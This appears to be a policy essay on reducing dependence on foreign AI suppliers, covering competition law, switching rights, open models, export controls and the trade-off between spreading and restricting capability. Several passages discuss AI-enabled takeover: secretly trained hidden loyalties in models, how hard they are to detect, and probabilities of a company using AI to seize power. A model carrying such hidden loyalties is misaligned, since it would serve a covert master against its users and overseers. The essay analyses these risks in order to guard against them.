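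Gaia-X, Europe's last big joint cloud effort, shows the risk of vague goals. It was meant to link European cloud providers, but its chief executive later acknowledged that the participants had never agreed on what digital sovereignty meant, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. European providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 26 to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2020. Gaia-X began only at the end of that period and did not reverse the decline.

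### Competition law

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that American policy aim to increase competition among compute providers, make it easier for smaller developers to compete, and keep the channels through which AI reaches customers open to everyone.

His main historical example is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. AT&T's profits paid for Bell Labs, which did much of the work behind the transistor and the laser. But AT&T kept some inventions, including an answering machine, off the market because they might have hurt its telephone business. In 1956 it settled a government antitrust case by agreeing to license more than 7,800 patents without royalties. Economists later found that the licensing raised follow-on innovation outside telecommunications by about 15 per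 cent. The case took seven years, though, and AI companies can go from far behind to first place in less time than that.

Merger control works faster because authorities can act before a deal closes. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Deals in which no company is bought are harder to police. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but cleared it.

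Authorities can also limit vertical integration, either by splitting a company up or by making it treat rivals as it treats itself. A split can raise prices for customers, because each separate company adds its own markup. An equal-treatment rule would avoid the extra markups, but regulators would have to check what the company charges its own departments. A narrower remedy is to ban exclusive deals. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making such deals to distribute its Gemini app, in a case about its search monopoly.

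A right to switch suppliers reduces dependence by shortening the time a customer needs to replace a service. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud customers can leave with no more than two months' notice, and providers normally have 30 days to complete the move. Switching fees become illegal in January 2027. If such rules cut a firm's switching time from 20 days to 10, they would halve what it loses if its supplier cuts it off. The firm would still have to retest its agents on the new model, because no law can make two models behave alike. The right also doesn't help much when rivals have no spare capacity, or when one government can give orders to all of them.

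Corrigan also warns that more competition is not always better. Economists have found that competition encourages innovation up to a point, beyond which firms earn too little to pay for research.

Competition law can also hinder safety efforts. A court sees an agreement among rivals to delay a product the same way whether they want to prevent a disaster or raise prices. In September 2026, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

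Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies share information about a dangerous flaw while forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. It would offer less legal protection for a joint pause, which restricts supply by design.

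### Open models and fallbacks

A government that wants an AI model no foreign company can withdraw can adapt a published one or train its own. Of the 25 model projects in CNAS's index that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. The countries behind those projects can keep their copies, but Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, is closed, so they have no assurance of an open successor.

About 40 per cent of the model projects now train from scratch, and CNAS attributes the increase to fear of being cut off. Training from scratch can have a modest cost. A group led by the Korean company SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion weights in about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Renting those chips at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $5 million to $8 million, less than a fiftieth of the compute bill for the largest runs at the end of 2025. Salaries, data and failed experiments would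 add to that.

All the models that countries have trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. They can still be good enough for some work. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss public model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

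Governments can also encourage companies to publish weights, for example by buying services that use open models. Delaying publication lets the developer earn money from the model first. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launching it. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that rising prices, national-security restrictions and the race between countries seriously threaten the goal of open, widely accessible AI.

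A fallback is the cheapest measure for a single firm. In the earlier example, it saved the imaginary firm $16 million in a 20-day cut-off, while renting enough chips to run a large open model costs about $1.1 million a year. The fallback pays for itself if the chance of such a cut-off is above about 7 per cent a year, or somewhat more once the firm pays engineers to keep it working. If every firm reserved idle chips, though, rental prices would rise and fallbacks would become less attractive. A regulator could reduce the waste of idle chips by requiring fallbacks only for hospitals, banks and other essential services.

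### Cotra's two proposals

None of these measures stops a company from keeping its best system to itself. Cotra would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally to any outside buyer. This would prevent a company from building a secret lead, and rivals could learn from the model as soon as its developer did. It would also make the published lag figures more reliable.

The rule would need several supporting rules to work. A company could technically comply while charging a million dollars per question, or while offering so little capacity that nobody else could do much with the model. Someone would have to decide which of the many versions produced during training count as models in use. Even with an identical model, a company with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies. The rule would protect customers from a hidden lead, but they would still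 be renting the model and could be cut off.

The proposal's main drawback is that it would put dangerous models on sale. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone or stop using it. The rule might improve safety in one respect, since a company would have to make a model safe enough for customers before relying on it for its own research. But it might also push a company in a close race to release models before it had finished testing them.

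She also proposes requiring companies to train models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. This would make a takeover harder even for a company with a large lead. It would work less well against governments, which can change the law. It also leaves open whose law applies when a Brazilian hospital uses an American model and the two countries' laws conflict.

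Both proposals need an outside party to check that companies comply, as Cotra says. Checking sales is fairly easy, but finding a hidden loyalty in a model is technically hard. An inspector who can see a company's training could also leak its methods. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and three other companies endorsed independent assessments in a joint text in Paris on 9 November. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

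### Export controls and international principles

China's proposed export controls could change the kind of access foreigners have to Chinese AI. On 16 October 2026 the government published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and the government promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

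A foreign business could keep using a Chinese model that runs in China, but might need Beijing's approval to run a restricted one in its own data centre. This would favour the form of access that Beijing can most easily switch off. Countries could keep the open models they already have, but future releases might need an official licence. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that it wants to prevent misuse. But exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). Countries that hoped to escape American control by using Chinese models now face a similar risk from China.

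Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the agreement could cover both countries, but their membership makes strict terms unlikely.

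The compact would not give any country chips or models, and nothing in the announced plan would limit cut-offs, but it might reduce the danger that dependence becomes political power. Buyers would learn more about what they rely on from independent checks, and disclosure would make it harder to keep a lead secret. A promise to give foreign customers notice before withdrawing a model would do more to reduce dependence. A firm that needs 20 days to switch would lose nothing in a cut-off announced 20 days ahead, if its replacement were just as good. Governments would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and the United States treated the June case as an emergency.

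### Spreading capability or holding it back

Measures that spread AI capabilities reduce dependence, but they also give more people dangerous abilities and leave the leading organisations less time to work on safety. Restrictions have the opposite effects. The disagreement over which approach is better is partly about how many people one would have to trust.

If each holder of a dangerous model had a 0.1 per cent chance of using it for a serious attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 1 per cent with 10 holders and 63 per cent with 1,000. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them after an attack, and safeguards on downloaded models are easier to remove than those on a service the developer runs. These are strong reasons to hold back models that can do great harm before anyone has a defence.

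By contrast, the risk of a company abusing its power falls when several companies have equally good AI. Suppose a company with the only advanced AI has a 5 per cent chance of using it to seize power. If three companies have equally good AI, and one honest company is enough to stop the others, a seizure could succeed only if all three were dishonest. If their chances are independent, the probability of that is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, accordingly recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It also argues that some safeguards have to be in place before AI research speeds up, because a concentration of power could be as hard to reverse as a release of model weights.

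Together, the two examples support having a few independent holders of the most dangerous models and wide access to everything else. Going from one holder to three removes most of the danger of a monopoly and adds little danger of misuse, while going from three to thousands adds a lot. But three American companies that must all obey the same president are not independent, so the holders would need to be in different countries, and everyone else would still depend on them.

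Supervised access lets those left out use a model without giving them its weights. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed letting "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the restricted American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Macron argued that the United States would benefit too, because nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment, according to Internazionale's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). The supplier can watch for misuse and stop it, which it can't do with a downloaded model. But partners must accept surveillance of their requests, and they depend on staying in favour with whoever decides which partners are trusted.

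Supervision can also only delay attackers. Open-weight models reach a given level of cybersecurity skill about four to seven months after closed ones, so defenders with early access have roughly that long to repair their software before attackers can download a similar model. A large software company can install a fix in days, but half a year may be too short for hospitals and power stations, which often run equipment that nobody has updated for years.
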